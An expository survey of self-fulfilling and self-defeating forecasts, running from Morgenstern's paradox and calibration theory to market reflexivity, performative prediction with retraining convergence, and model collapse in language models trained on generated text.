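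For several quantities, such as the prices of many goods, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces step 4. The endless chain of reactions doesn't prove Morgenstern's conclusion, because there can be a forecast that is still exactly right after people react to it. His Holmes story doesn't satisfy premise 3, since Holmes has two stations to choose from and nothing in between. Holmes can randomize instead, as in the spam filter game. Morgenstern reused the story in his 1944 book on game theory with John von Neumann.

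### An election forecast

Suppose a candidate would get 52 percent of the vote if the forecast showed an even race, but some supporters stay home when the candidate looks safe. The candidate's actual share is 0.52 − k(p − 0.5), where p is the published forecast and k measures how strongly voters react to it. In the weeks before the vote, the forecaster publishes a forecast, polls voters who have heard it, publishes the result as the new forecast, and repeats.

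| Forecast | k = 0.4 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Second | 0.512 | 0.49 |
| Third | 0.5152 | 0.535 |
| Fourth | 0.5139 | 0.4675 |
| Fifth | 0.5144 | 0.5688 |

With k = 0.4, the forecasts settle at about 0.514. With k = 1.5, a correct forecast also exists, at 0.508, but each correction overshoots it by more than the last, as under the earlier rule −1.5x + 1, and the predicted winner keeps changing. The 1954 argument applies to both columns because it proves only that a correct forecast exists, not that repeated correction will reach it.

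A negative k describes a *bandwagon effect*, in which voters move towards whoever is ahead. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* connects this with people's long-observed tendency to conform to majority opinion. With k = −0.5, repeated correction raises the forecast steadily from 0.52 to 0.54, where it is correct. By then the forecast has added two points to the share the candidate would have had if the race had looked even.

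### Testing continuity and knowledge of the response

Votes come in whole numbers, so no real electorate responds continuously, but this weakens the argument only slightly. If each of a million voters switches at a different forecast, R moves in steps of one millionth, and some forecast comes within a millionth of the outcome it produces. R makes a large jump only if many voters switch at the same forecast.

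A jump in the outcome, however large, can prevent a correct forecast only if it is downward. Suppose a party needs 5 percent of the vote to enter parliament, and its supporters desert it when the forecast is lower. A forecast of 4.9 percent might lead to a result of 3 percent, and a forecast of 5.1 percent to a result of 6 percent. If R is flat on each side of the threshold, forecasts of 3 percent and 6 percent are both correct. In general, as the forecast rises from 0 to 100 percent, the outcome starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it. It can get from above to below without equaling the forecast only by jumping down.

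Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct version. This is less certain for whole economies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct prediction unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

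The forecaster also has to know R, and Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. In the election with k = 1.5, if only half the voters believed the forecast, k would fall to 0.75 and the correct forecast would rise from 0.508 to 0.511. If k were really 1.5 but the forecaster thought it was 0.4, the forecaster would publish 0.514 and the candidate would lose with 49.9 percent. Palacio-Vera also cites Rothschild's 1964 model of a crop market, in which the price converges if the public forecast is perfect but never reaches equilibrium if it isn't.

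In Palacio-Vera's own model, people are either *hermits*, who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, or *trackers*, who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. Both revise their expectations after each error. With enough hermits, a forecaster who could predict correctly in private can also do so in public, even without knowing how much people believe the forecast. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast completely, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private one was possible. The forecaster would then be right to announce either a bank's survival or its collapse, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other.

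If the response is a fixed straight line, as in the election, two forecasts and their outcomes are enough to find it. Otherwise the forecaster may try the forecasts on some people first. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse a navigation company that tests a model on selected users in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test users behave as the model predicted and the wider population does the reverse. The company can measure the share of test users who changed their route because of the predictions, and the paper uses that share to bound the model's error. The more the predictions change behaviour, the less the company can learn from the test about everyone else.

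### An event that contradicts its forecast

Suppose a river will flood a town unless the town puts up barriers, and it puts them up exactly when the published probability of a flood is at least 0.5. Any forecast below 0.5 then guarantees a flood, and any other forecast prevents one, so no forecast equals the probability that results from publishing it. Anyone who knows the forecaster's algorithm can predict perfectly whether the town will flood, even though the algorithm's own forecasts are always wrong. Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, credits this kind of example to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1985.

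A weaker aim is *calibration*, which means that events given a probability of 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. For each value p, let n(p) be the number of days on which the forecaster announced p, and m(p) the number of those days on which the event happened. The calibration error is

Σ |m(p) − p·n(p)|,

summed over all the values announced. If a forecaster announces 30 percent on 100 days and it rains on 40 of them, those days contribute 10 to the error.

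A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. If rain falls every other day, a constant forecast of 50 percent is perfectly calibrated, and so is a forecast of 100 percent on rainy days and 0 percent on dry days. Yet no deterministic rule is calibrated against every sequence. In the flood town, the flood happens whenever the forecast is below one half and does not happen otherwise, so each day adds at least one half to the error. All the errors at a given forecast value have the same sign, so they never cancel, and the total after T days is at least T/2.

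Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved a similar impossibility for Bayesian forecasters, who start from a set of prior beliefs and update them by the rules of probability. Dawid had shown in 1982 that such forecasters are always certain they will turn out calibrated, but Oakes showed that no prior beliefs can guarantee it. His counterexample sets the true chance of rain at p + ½ when the forecast p is one half or less, and at 1 − p when it is more. After a forecast of 30 percent it rains 80 percent of the time, and after a forecast of 70 percent it rains 30 percent of the time. No forecast equals the chance of rain that follows it.

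### Randomized forecasts

Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated on any sequence of events. Their later survey, *Calibration* (2011), gives a short proof.

1. Restrict the forecaster to the values 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, and treat forecasting as a zero-sum game in which Nature chooses the weather and tries to raise the calibration error.
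2. Suppose Nature had to reveal its plan first, including any probabilities in it but not the results of its random draws. The forecaster could then work out each day's chance of rain and announce the nearest allowed value, which would be almost calibrated.
3. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, if the forecaster can do this well against every plan that Nature might reveal, a single randomized strategy does as well against all of them without seeing any plan.

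Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain how a forecaster can do this. For each allowed value, the forecaster keeps a running surplus, the number of rainy days minus the number that the forecasts implied. The surplus at 0 can't be negative and the surplus at 1 can't be positive. If some value has a surplus of exactly zero, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring values with a positive surplus at the lower one and a negative surplus at the upper one. The forecaster chooses between them at random, so that today's error tends to offset past errors.

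Suppose the surplus is 6 at a forecast of 0.4 and −3 at 0.5. The forecaster announces 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3. The effect on the record is each possible change in a surplus, multiplied by the size of that surplus and by the probability of announcing that forecast. If it rains, the record gets worse by 1.2 at 0.4 and better by 1.0 at 0.5. If it stays dry, it gets better by 0.8 at 0.4 and worse by 1.0 at 0.5. The expected net harm is 0.2 either way, and a finer grid of forecasts makes it smaller. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the forecaster repairs a track record without predicting tomorrow's weather.

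Like Hedge, the theorem requires the adversary to choose the outcome without seeing the forecaster's current draw. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) states this condition explicitly. If the flood town waits for the published number before deciding about the barriers, randomizing doesn't help, because every number the forecaster might draw is wrong by at least one half. People can react to a public forecast only after seeing it, so Foster and Vohra's theorem doesn't answer Morgenstern.

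### Pooling similar forecasts

A forecaster can stay calibrated even when people see the forecast before acting, if calibration is defined a little less precisely. Ordinary calibration treats days with a forecast of 69.9 percent separately from days with a forecast of 70 percent, although hardly anyone would act differently on the two. Foster and Hart's *continuous calibration* pools nearby forecasts. A deterministic forecaster can achieve it even under what they call leakiness, meaning that people may choose their actions after learning the forecast. Vovk's version of the forecaster looks for a value at which the past errors of similar forecasts, weighted by their similarity, sum to zero. The weights vary smoothly, so if no such value exists, the sum has the same sign everywhere and the forecaster announces 0 or 1.

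In the flood town, such a forecaster would announce probabilities slightly below and slightly above one half, and floods would come on about half the days. These forecasts are calibrated when pooled together, but a resident who noticed whether each one was above or below one half would know whether a flood was coming.

Perdomo (2025) extends this approach in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* to models that make a forecast for each person, such as a patient's risk of heart disease. The outcome may depend on the forecast in any way, even with sudden jumps, but the forecast must not change the features the model uses, such as age and past smoking. Perdomo takes an online algorithm whose forecasts pass a chosen set of tests on any sequence and converts it into a single randomized model. With suitable algorithms, the model's average error on those tests shrinks as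 1/√n after n cases. The choice of tests matters, because no forecaster in the flood town could pass both a test on forecasts below one half and a test on the rest.

Perdomo regards this as an answer to Morgenstern but also proves that a model can pass every test of this kind and still have the highest loss of any model available. If people follow a forecast so closely that R(p) = p, every forecast is calibrated. But a forecast of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, the highest of any constant forecast, while forecasts of 0 and 1 have no error.

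Vovk describes a decision-maker trapped by a false belief. Each round the decision-maker chooses 0 or 1, and the world copies the choice. If both are 0 the loss is 1, and if both are 1 the loss is 0. A decision-maker who believes that the world always produces 0 will choose 0, because choosing 1 would then give a loss of 2. The world produces 0, which confirms the belief, and the decision-maker loses 1 every round without discovering that choosing 1 would reduce the loss to 0. The policy regret is therefore 1 per round. To avoid the trap, the decision-maker has to try actions that look bad on the evidence so far. Models repeatedly fitted to data that they have changed can get stuck in the same way.

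### How quickly the error can shrink

The calibration results require the total error to grow more slowly than T, the number of days. Foster and Vohra's method achieves growth of T^(2/3). If forecasts are limited to m allowed values, rounding adds an error of up to about T/m. Chance variation adds about √n for a value announced n times, or at most about √(mT) across all values. Setting m to about T^(1/3) balances the two errors. Over a million days, that means about 100 allowed values and, leaving constants aside, a total error of about 10,000, or an average of one percentage point a day.

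No one improved the exponent for over two decades, until Dagan, Golowich and colleagues reduced it by a small unspecified amount in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024). They study a board game in which each cell stands for a range of forecasts. A plus sign means that the event has happened too often when the forecast was in that range, and a minus sign means that it has happened too rarely. One player points to an empty cell. The other may erase plus signs to the right of it and minus signs to the left, and must then place a new sign in the cell. The fewer signs the second player can leave on the board, the lower the error a forecaster can achieve.

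The erasing rule reflects how a forecaster can repair a record. If it has rained too often on days with a 40 percent forecast, the forecaster can announce 40 percent again on a day when the true chance is lower. Dagan and colleagues found a way to keep the number of signs low by favouring minus signs after a move has erased many minus signs, and plus signs after a move has erased many plus signs.

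Dai and Fishelson simplified this strategy and obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.6629. For a million days, this lowers the error bound from 10,000 to about 9,500. Their proof uses the minimax theorem, so it doesn't provide an efficient algorithm, but *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives one that also beats T^(2/3). Dagan and colleagues proved that an adversary who ignores the forecasts can force an error of about T^0.54389, or about 1,800 for a million days, so the best possible rate lies between this lower bound and the upper bounds.

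Pooling similar forecasts removes this gap. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that an adaptive adversary can force a pooled error of at least 9√T/155 over T days, which is about 58 for a million days. Earlier algorithms kept the error to a constant times √T. Pooling makes good calibration much easier and also lets people see the forecasts first.

### El Farol, Soros and Lucas

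In markets, people make money by acting on forecasts, so the response can be fast and large. The economist Brian Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994) gives a simple example of the difficulty. A hundred people decide each week whether to go to the El Farol bar in Santa Fe, which is pleasant only if no more than 60 come. If everyone believed the same forecast, a prediction of 60 or fewer would bring all 100, and a prediction above 60 would bring nobody. As in the flood town, the outcome jumps downward as the forecast rises, so no shared forecast comes true.

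Arthur gave each simulated person several rules for predicting attendance, such as last week's figure or the average of the past four weeks. Each person followed whichever of their rules had recently been most accurate. Average attendance soon settled near 60, but weekly attendance kept fluctuating and people kept changing rules, because any rule that too many of them adopted stopped working. In the terms introduced earlier, this is average convergence without last-iterate convergence. The bar can still be overcrowded often when average attendance is 60. If each of the 100 people independently went with probability 0.6, attendance would average 60, but the bar would be overcrowded on almost half of all nights.

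The investor George Soros argued in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987) that investors' beliefs affect market prices, prices affect companies, and the companies' results then affect beliefs. He called this loop *reflexivity*. One of his examples was the conglomerate boom of the 1960s. Suppose a firm with a million shares earns $1 a share, and investors who expect growth pay $20 a share. It issues 500,000 new shares to buy a $10 million company that also earns $1 million a year. Earnings are now $2 million on 1.5 million shares, or $1.33 a share. Earnings per share have grown as investors expected, although neither business has improved, and the loop continues until investors doubt the growth. Soros gave no measurable condition for when such a loop grows and when it dies out, which makes the theory hard to test.

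Robert Lucas applied a similar point to economic policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Suppose unemployment falls by half a point for each point that inflation exceeds expectations. If people expect 2 percent and inflation varies around it, past data will show unemployment falling when inflation rises. A government might conclude that a permanent 5 percent inflation rate would cut unemployment by 1.5 points. But once people expect 5 percent, the effect disappears. The *Lucas critique* is that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people's expectations depend on the policy. Lucas proposed modeling the preferences and technology behind people's choices, which a new policy would presumably leave unchanged, but this remedy depends on how accurately the model describes the way people choose.

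### Stock predictors after publication

Financial economists have published many variables that predict which shares will outperform others. A fund can use one by buying the shares it ranks highest and betting against those it ranks lowest. If investors put enough money into these trades, prices adjust and the predictor weakens. A predictor could also weaken after publication because part of the original result was luck, since researchers try many variables and journals publish those that worked.

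To separate the two explanations, McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 published predictors over three periods: the original study's sample, the gap between the end of that sample and publication, and the time after publication. If the original returns were luck, they should fall as soon as the sample ends. If traders are removing them, most of the fall should come after publication, when most traders learn of the predictor. The average portfolio earned 0.58 percent a month in the original samples. Compared with that, returns were 26 percent lower in the gap and 58 percent lower after publication.

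McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 percent as an upper limit on statistical bias, since some traders will have seen drafts of the papers, and attribute the remaining 32 points to trading prompted by publication. Two findings support this: the decline was greater for predictors with higher original returns, and returns fell less among shares that are risky or expensive to trade. The average predictor kept 42 percent of its original return, which is consistent with traders stopping once the remaining profit no longer covers their costs and risks.

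Later studies disagree about how much of the decline comes from bias and how much from trading. Chen and Zimmermann (2020), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, estimated that bias accounts for only about 12 percent of the original returns, which leaves more of the decline for trading to explain. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, examined 241 predictors in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Flukes of American data should not have worked abroad at all, so this result also favours trading, provided that funds find it harder to exploit predictors in other countries.

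Linnainmaa and Roberts (2018), in *The History of the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, tested accounting-based predictors on the decades before the original samples began, when no one could have been trading on the published research. Most of the predictors were also much weaker in those decades than in the original samples. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, searched 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that had predicted returns in the past. About half of the ratios' predictive power remained after the original sample periods, much the same as for predictors from journals. Publication can't explain the decline of ratios that no one had published, so 32 points is probably too high an estimate of its effect. Trading may still explain part of that decline, because funds with the same data could have found the ratios themselves.

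## Retraining on data that the model has changed

When a model's accuracy drops, its owner usually collects recent data, fits the model again and deploys the new version. If the old version had changed the data, the new one will change them again, so the owner has to keep retraining. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked whether this process settles on a model and whether that model is any good. Their paper, *Performative Prediction*, introduced the field of the same name. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the name comes from the philosophy of language. Saying "I promise" is performative because it makes a promise instead of describing one.

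### Stable and optimal models

Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the average loss of model θ on the data that arise while model φ is in use. Retraining replaces φ with the θ that makes this number smallest. The *performative risk* of θ is Risk(θ, D(θ)), its average loss on the data that it brings about itself. Two kinds of model are of interest:

- A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if no other θ has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ_S)). Retraining returns it unchanged.
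- A model θ_O is *performatively optimal* if no other θ has a lower performative risk Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The 1954 argument about public forecasts concerned whether a single published number could be exactly right. Here a model makes a separate prediction for each person, and people may change their features as well as their outcomes. The model usually has a limited form, such as a weighted sum of features, so it always makes some errors. A stable model is therefore the best fit to the data its use produces, but not necessarily a correct forecast.

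An owner can check stability by refitting the model on data already in hand and seeing whether the new fit is any better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts them even when a better model exists. Optimality is much harder to check because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the owner would have to compare the model with every alternative on the data that the alternative would produce, and those data appear only after the alternative is deployed.

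### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can represent whether a borrower repays a bank loan. Borrowers belong to one of two groups. The bank forecasts a repayment chance of ½ + θ for the first group and ½ − θ for the second, and picks θ to minimize the squared error. The true chances are ½ + μ + εθ and ½ − μ − εθ, where μ reflects the real difference between the groups and ε sets how strongly the forecast affects repayment.

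When μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ, because the best fit to the data is always the true value. Starting from 0.2, θ becomes 0.24, 0.248 and then 0.2496, approaching the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The performative risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. The table gives the results for the first group.

| Model | Forecast | Actual repayment rate | Expected squared error |
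|---|---|---|---|
| First fit, θ = 0.2 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has the lowest error even though its forecasts are too high on average. Overstating the repayment rate by 6.7 points adds 0.0044 to the squared error, but it also raises actual repayment from 75 to 76.7 percent. Outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict, so this rise reduces the squared error by 0.0086.

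It isn't obvious that anyone should want this. In the second group, the optimal model forecasts 16.7 percent and actual repayment falls from 25 to 23.3 percent, so the bank gets more predictable customers by causing some of them to default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering* the data, as opposed to learning from them. Minimizing a loss function favors predictable outcomes, whether or not they are good. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with low scores. If help raises a student's chance from 10 to 50 percent, the expected squared error of even a perfectly calibrated forecast rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so by this measure the school would do better not to help.

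### When retraining converges

The main theorem uses three quantities.

- The *sensitivity* L limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models are a distance d apart, one could turn the data distribution of one into that of the other by moving the data points an average distance of at most Ld.
- The *strong convexity* γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward as the model moves away from its best value.
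- The *smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model change.

The feedback strength is ρ = Lβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the current model's distance from it by at most ρ. Mathematicians call this geometric shrinkage a *linear rate*.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof. Let G(θ) be the model produced by retraining on the data D(θ). For simplicity, assume the best fits lie inside the allowed range of models, not on its edge.

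1. Take any two models, θ and φ. On the data D(φ), the average slope of the loss at G(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is the best fit there.
2. On the data D(θ), the best fit is G(θ). Strong convexity then makes the slope at G(φ) at least γ times the distance between G(φ) and G(θ).
3. The slope at G(φ) differs between the two cases only because the data differ. The data move by at most L times the distance between θ and φ, so the slope changes by at most βL times that distance.
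4. Hence γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ βL‖θ − φ‖, and dividing by γ gives ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖. If ρ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, and Banach's theorem supplies the single stable model and the convergence.

In the coin example, L = 0.2 and β = γ = 2, so ρ = 0.2, and the distance to 0.25 shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. Convergence slows sharply as ρ approaches 1. Reducing the distance to a hundredth of its initial size takes 3 rounds when ρ is 0.2, up to 44 when it is 0.9, and up to 459 when it is 0.99.

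The stable model also becomes more sensitive to small changes in people's behaviour. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) gives a similar coin example, where a shift of δ in behaviour moves the stable forecast by δ/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, a shift of one percentage point moves the forecast by ten points. Two populations that are hard to tell apart in a sample can therefore have very different stable forecasts.

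Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of the theorem's conditions is missing. One example uses a loss without curvature, which violates strong convexity. Let the model be a number θ between −1 and 1, let the outcome be y = Lθ, and let the loss be yθ. After the owner deploys θ = 0.5, the outcome is 0.5L. The loss of a new model φ on this outcome is 0.5Lφ, which is lowest at φ = −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome negative, so retraining then gives 1, and it alternates between −1 and 1 forever. This happens for every positive L, however small, because the best fit depends only on the sign of the outcome. The model θ = 0 is stable, but retraining reaches it only by starting there. With fixed data, strong convexity mainly speeds up learning, but here convergence depends on it.

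When ρ is above 1, finding a stable model may be infeasible for any method, as Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*. But *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a stable mixture of models is easier to find.

### How good the stable model is

Convergence does not guarantee a low loss, so Perdomo and colleagues separately bound the distance between stable and optimal models. Suppose that moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most K. Then every stable model lies within 2KL/γ of every optimal one. To see why, let d be the distance between a stable model and an optimal one.

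1. On the stable model's data, the stable model is the best fit. By strong convexity, the optimal model's loss there is higher by at least γd²/2.
2. On its own data, the optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data. So the optimal model's loss must fall by at least γd²/2 when its own data replace the stable model's.
3. The two sets of data are at most Ld apart, so the optimal model's loss can differ between them by at most KLd. Hence γd²/2 ≤ KLd, which gives d ≤ 2KL/γ.

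For the coin, with θ between 0 and ½ so that the forecasts remain probabilities, the bound on the distance between the stable and optimal forecasts is 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.083. When people respond more strongly, the bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose that publishing a forecast θ makes an event happen with probability 0.2 + 0.6θ. The feedback strength is 0.6, so retraining converges from any start to a forecast of 0.5, which exactly matches the resulting probability. But 0.5 is also the worst forecast available, with an expected squared error of 0.25. The optimal forecasts are 0 and 1, each with an error of 0.2. The bound is 0.6, and the actual distance is 0.5, half of the range.

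The loss function in this example is strongly convex, but the performative risk is concave and peaks at 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this can happen even when ρ is below 1. This shape makes optimal models hard to find by small adjustments, because improving the forecast step by step leads to 0 or 1, depending on the starting point. Both are equally good in this symmetric example, but in general one could be much worse than the other.

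### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on credit records from a public data competition. The records covered 18,357 people, 45 percent of whom had defaulted. A simulated lender used logistic regression to predict default from ten features, with a penalty on large weights that made the loss strongly convex. Borrowers could change three of the features, which were the share of their available credit they used and their numbers of open credit lines and real estate loans. Each borrower shifted these features by L times the lender's weights, in the direction that lowered their predicted risk. Their actual chance of default stayed the same.

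Retraining converged within a few rounds when L was small and failed to converge when it was large. In a version with only two features, the model settled close to the optimal one at low sensitivity and oscillated at high sensitivity. With the penalty used, the theorem guarantees convergence only when L is below about 0.02, and only one tested setting, 0.01, was that low. The theorem's condition therefore seems much stricter than necessary for this problem. The experiment supports the general pattern but doesn't show which side of the threshold a real lender is on, because the researchers chose the formula for the borrowers' response.

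The theorem also assumes that the owner knows the data distribution after each deployment. When the owner has only samples, retraining still gets close to the stable model and stays near it, but the number of examples needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of features. An owner can instead make one small adjustment to the model for each new example. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the choice between deploying after every adjustment and making many adjustments before deploying. Making many adjustments before each deployment takes more data in total but fewer deployments, and it works better when the feedback is strong.

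### Populations that respond gradually

So far, the data have depended only on the current model. But real borrowers take time to hear about a new scoring rule and to close old accounts. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) lets the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data. If each of these influences has sensitivity at most L, retraining converges when L(1 + β/γ) is below 1. When β = γ, as in the coin example, this condition requires L to be below ½ rather than just below 1.

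Their example shows why the stricter condition is necessary. Let the new outcome be 1 + L × (last outcome) + L × (forecast), and let the owner always publish the last outcome as the next forecast. The two influences add up, so each forecast is 1 + 2L × (previous forecast). With L = 0.6 and a first forecast of 1, the next ones are 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they keep growing. Without the influence of past data, each forecast would be 1 + 0.6 × (previous forecast), and the forecasts would converge to 2.5.

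Waiting for the population to settle before retraining doesn't help here. If the owner keeps publishing θ, the outcome settles at 2.5 + 1.5θ. The long-run response is stronger than the immediate one, so a short trial of a new model would make the feedback look weaker than it is.

Past data do less harm when they only delay the response. Brown and colleagues also study k groups of equal size, in which one group responds to the current model, another to the model one round earlier, and so on. Retraining then converges whenever ρ is below 1, as before. They simulated three such groups with the credit records and found that retraining every round converged in less time, while retraining every third round needed fewer retrainings. At L = 25, the fastest group of borrowers got about 2 percent more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds, and this gap was similar under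 both schedules.

Several organizations may retrain on data that they all influence. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) extends the contraction theorem to this case by replacing ρ with the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of how strongly each model affects its own data and the others' data. Suppose two lenders each have a feedback strength of 0.5 on their own data and 0.6 on each other's. Either one would converge alone, but the largest eigenvalue of their matrix is 1.1, so the theorem no longer guarantees convergence.

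### Strong feedback and stable signals

On many platforms, the model strongly influences the outcomes it predicts. A video site shows people the videos it expects them to watch, so its predictions partly determine what they watch. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can still converge if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model.

Suppose the average outcome for an item is a·f* + b·f. Here f is the model's prediction, and f* is the *stable signal*, such as the quality of a video. The number b is the strength of the feedback. The owner minimizes the squared error plus a penalty of δf², which discourages large predictions. If the average outcome is m, the best prediction is m/(1 + δ), so each round of retraining gives

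f → (a·f* + b·f)/(1 + δ).

Each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by |b|/(1 + δ), so retraining converges when |b| is below 1 + δ. The limit is a·f*/(1 + δ − b). An owner can offset any amount of feedback with a large enough penalty. In ordinary machine learning, such a penalty stops a model from fitting the noise in a small sample, but here it is used to weaken the loop between the model and the data.

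With a = 1, b = 2 and δ = 4, predictions that start from 0 become 0.2f*, 0.28f*, 0.312f* and so on, approaching f*/3. Without the penalty, they would become f*, 3f*, 7f* and so on, growing without limit. The unpenalized loss does have a stable model, −f*, but if a video's quality is worth 3 minutes of watch time above the average, that model predicts 3 minutes below it.

| Model | Predicted minutes | Actual minutes |
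|---|---|---|
| Penalized limit, f*/3 | +1 | +5 |
| Unpenalized stable model, −f* | −3 | −3 |

The stable model is accurate but ranks the videos in reverse. It predicts that people won't watch the good videos, so the site hides them and people don't watch them. The penalized model ranks the videos correctly, but its predictions are a fifth of the actual values, so it is useful for ranking videos but not for forecasting watch time.

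If the owner does want the unpenalized stable model, they can calculate it from two rounds of retraining. In the example, the first change in the prediction is 0.2f* and the next is 0.08f*. Their ratio is 0.4, which equals b/(1 + δ), so b must be 2. The update rule then gives a·f*, and the stable model is a·f*/(1 − b). This works even when retraining diverges, but only if the response stays the same during both rounds.

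If only the ranking matters, the owner can rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of adding a penalty. Hardt proves that for any b ≥ 0 the predictions then turn towards f*, unless they start exactly opposite to it. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between them by at most b/(a + b). If 90 percent of the influence on clicks comes from the site's ranking and 10 percent from quality, this fraction is 0.9, and the tangent falls to a hundredth of its initial value within 44 rounds.

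Anagnostides and colleagues object to heavy penalties in general because they can remove the equilibria that matter. This can't happen in Hardt's main example, where the response is linear and there is only one equilibrium. Suppose instead that the outcome is twice the prediction, limited to the range from −1 to 1. Predictions of −1, 0 and 1 are then all stable. With a penalty of δ = 4, retraining from 1 gives 0.2, 0.08, 0.032 and so on, and only 0 remains stable. If 1 stood for a bank that depositors trust and −1 for one that they don't, the penalty would have removed both predictions and left only 0, which represents neither.

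A penalty can also distort the ranking when feedback differs between items, a case that Hardt's equations cover. With δ = 4, suppose one video has a quality of 1 and a feedback of 2, while another has a quality of 1.2 and no feedback. Their predictions converge to 1/3 and 0.24, so the lower-quality video ranks higher. The penalty preserves the ranking when feedback is the same for every item, which is unlikely on a site that promotes some videos much more than others. The result also requires a signal that is independent of the model. If recommendations gradually change people's tastes, f* changes too.

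### Language models trained on generated text

Developers train language models largely on web text, and a growing share of it comes from earlier language models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that training indiscriminately on such text causes irreversible defects. Rare content disappears first from the models' output. They named the effect *model collapse* and found it in language models and in two simpler kinds of generative model. Their language model was OPT-125m, which *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes was small even then.

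One cause is that every sample is finite. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of rolling a fair die ten times, making a new die whose probabilities match the results, and repeating the process. If no roll shows a 2, neither the new die nor any later die can show one. The chance that ten rolls miss a particular face is 16 percent, so the first round loses about one face on average. Error can also be added if the model is unable to represent the true distribution or training fails to find the best fit.

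Averaging over many runs can hide the damage done by retraining a model on its own output. Suppose a model estimates a coin's probability of heads from a set of flips, generates new flips from that estimate, and repeats the process. If the coin starts out fair, the average probability of heads across many separate runs stays at one half, yet every run ends with a coin that always lands the same way. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by what happens in a single run, because developers of large models can't afford to train many and average them.

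Researchers don't agree on what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several, including an error that grows without bound, a loss of diversity, slower improvement with more data, and content that never appears in real data. The die meets the second of these definitions because it loses all its diversity, but not the first, because probabilities stay between 0 and 1, which keeps its error bounded. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the popular account of collapse exaggerates the threat and that more likely harms have received too little attention.

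Much of the disagreement depends on whether the human text stays in the training data. In the die example, each round discards all earlier data. If each round instead kept the original rolls, and those rolls included every face, no face could reach a probability of zero. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that several studies found that accumulating real data reduces collapse, while training only on generated data makes it inevitable.

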